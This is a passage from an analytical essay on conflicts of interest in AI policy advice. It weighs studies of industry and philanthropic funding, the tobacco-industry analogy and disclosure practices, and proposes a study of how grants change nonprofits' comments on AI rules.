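In 2020 Mohamed Abdalla, who later criticised company-funded posts on the EU's expert group, and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces part of their comparison and endorses the argument that an industry facing regulation gains by spreading doubt about its risks. The analogy identifies a motive and a method, but it can't show how far industry funding has changed AI researchers' conclusions. The tobacco dispute was also about a fairly specific question, whether smoking causes disease, while people who worry about AI disagree over which harms matter most.

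*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* discusses an article that Rishi Bommasani and 16 others published in 2024 on how evidence should guide AI policy. Bommasani was later the first author of California's report on frontier AI. The article did not disclose that five of the 17 had ties to companies. The five included a vice president at Meta and a co-founder of World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company. *Pitfalls* argues that a policymaker who knew about these ties might read the article very differently. The studies of doctors suggest that some policymakers would, but that others wouldn't notice a disclosure.

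Other studies count how many research papers involve company funding or conflicts of interest. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that companies funded 0.6% of papers at leading AI conferences in 1998 and 9% in 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) finds a conflict in one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. The figures probably differ so much because a paper can have a conflict without company funding. The second paper reasonably takes no position on whether the conflicts do harm, since counting them can't show that.

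*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that most researchers know they should declare payments and shares, but that they vary in whether they mention past funding, special access to a company's data or collaboration with its staff. Legislators' disclosure forms also tend to miss access, which METR says affected its judgment calls at OpenAI.

### Applying the evidence to AI bills

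The findings on company money probably apply best to advisers whom AI companies pay directly. A legislator has good reason to expect such advisers to lean towards their funders on average. Cochrane's 27% can't be used to estimate how far they lean, because advice on a bill, unlike a drug trial, usually has no measured outcome.

These findings apply less well to philanthropic money, which pays for much of the advice in this field. The medical reviews compared company sponsorship with everything else, so a study funded by a foundation with strong opinions counted as independent. Bertrand and colleagues studied foundations attached to large companies and left out executives' personal gifts because they couldn't trace them. None of this research covers a donor like Dustin Moskovitz, though some influence on grantees is still plausible.

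The studies also didn't measure the effect of strong beliefs, so they give no reason to think that such beliefs distort advice less than money does. The study of soft drinks would have counted a nutritionist who had campaigned against sugar for 20 years and taken no industry money as having no conflict. By the same standard, an AI researcher who had long warned of human extinction, or had long ridiculed the idea, would have no conflict either.

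Researchers could start to fill the gap on philanthropy by applying the method of *Hall of Mirrors* to public comments on AI rules. They would compare how a nonprofit's comments changed after its first grant from a foundation with how similar nonprofits' comments changed over the same period. Epoch AI's list of donations and private foundations' tax returns would supply some of the dates. The study would need many nonprofits, because the debate has changed so quickly that almost everyone's position has moved since 2023. Advisers' convictions would be harder to study because they have no recorded start date.
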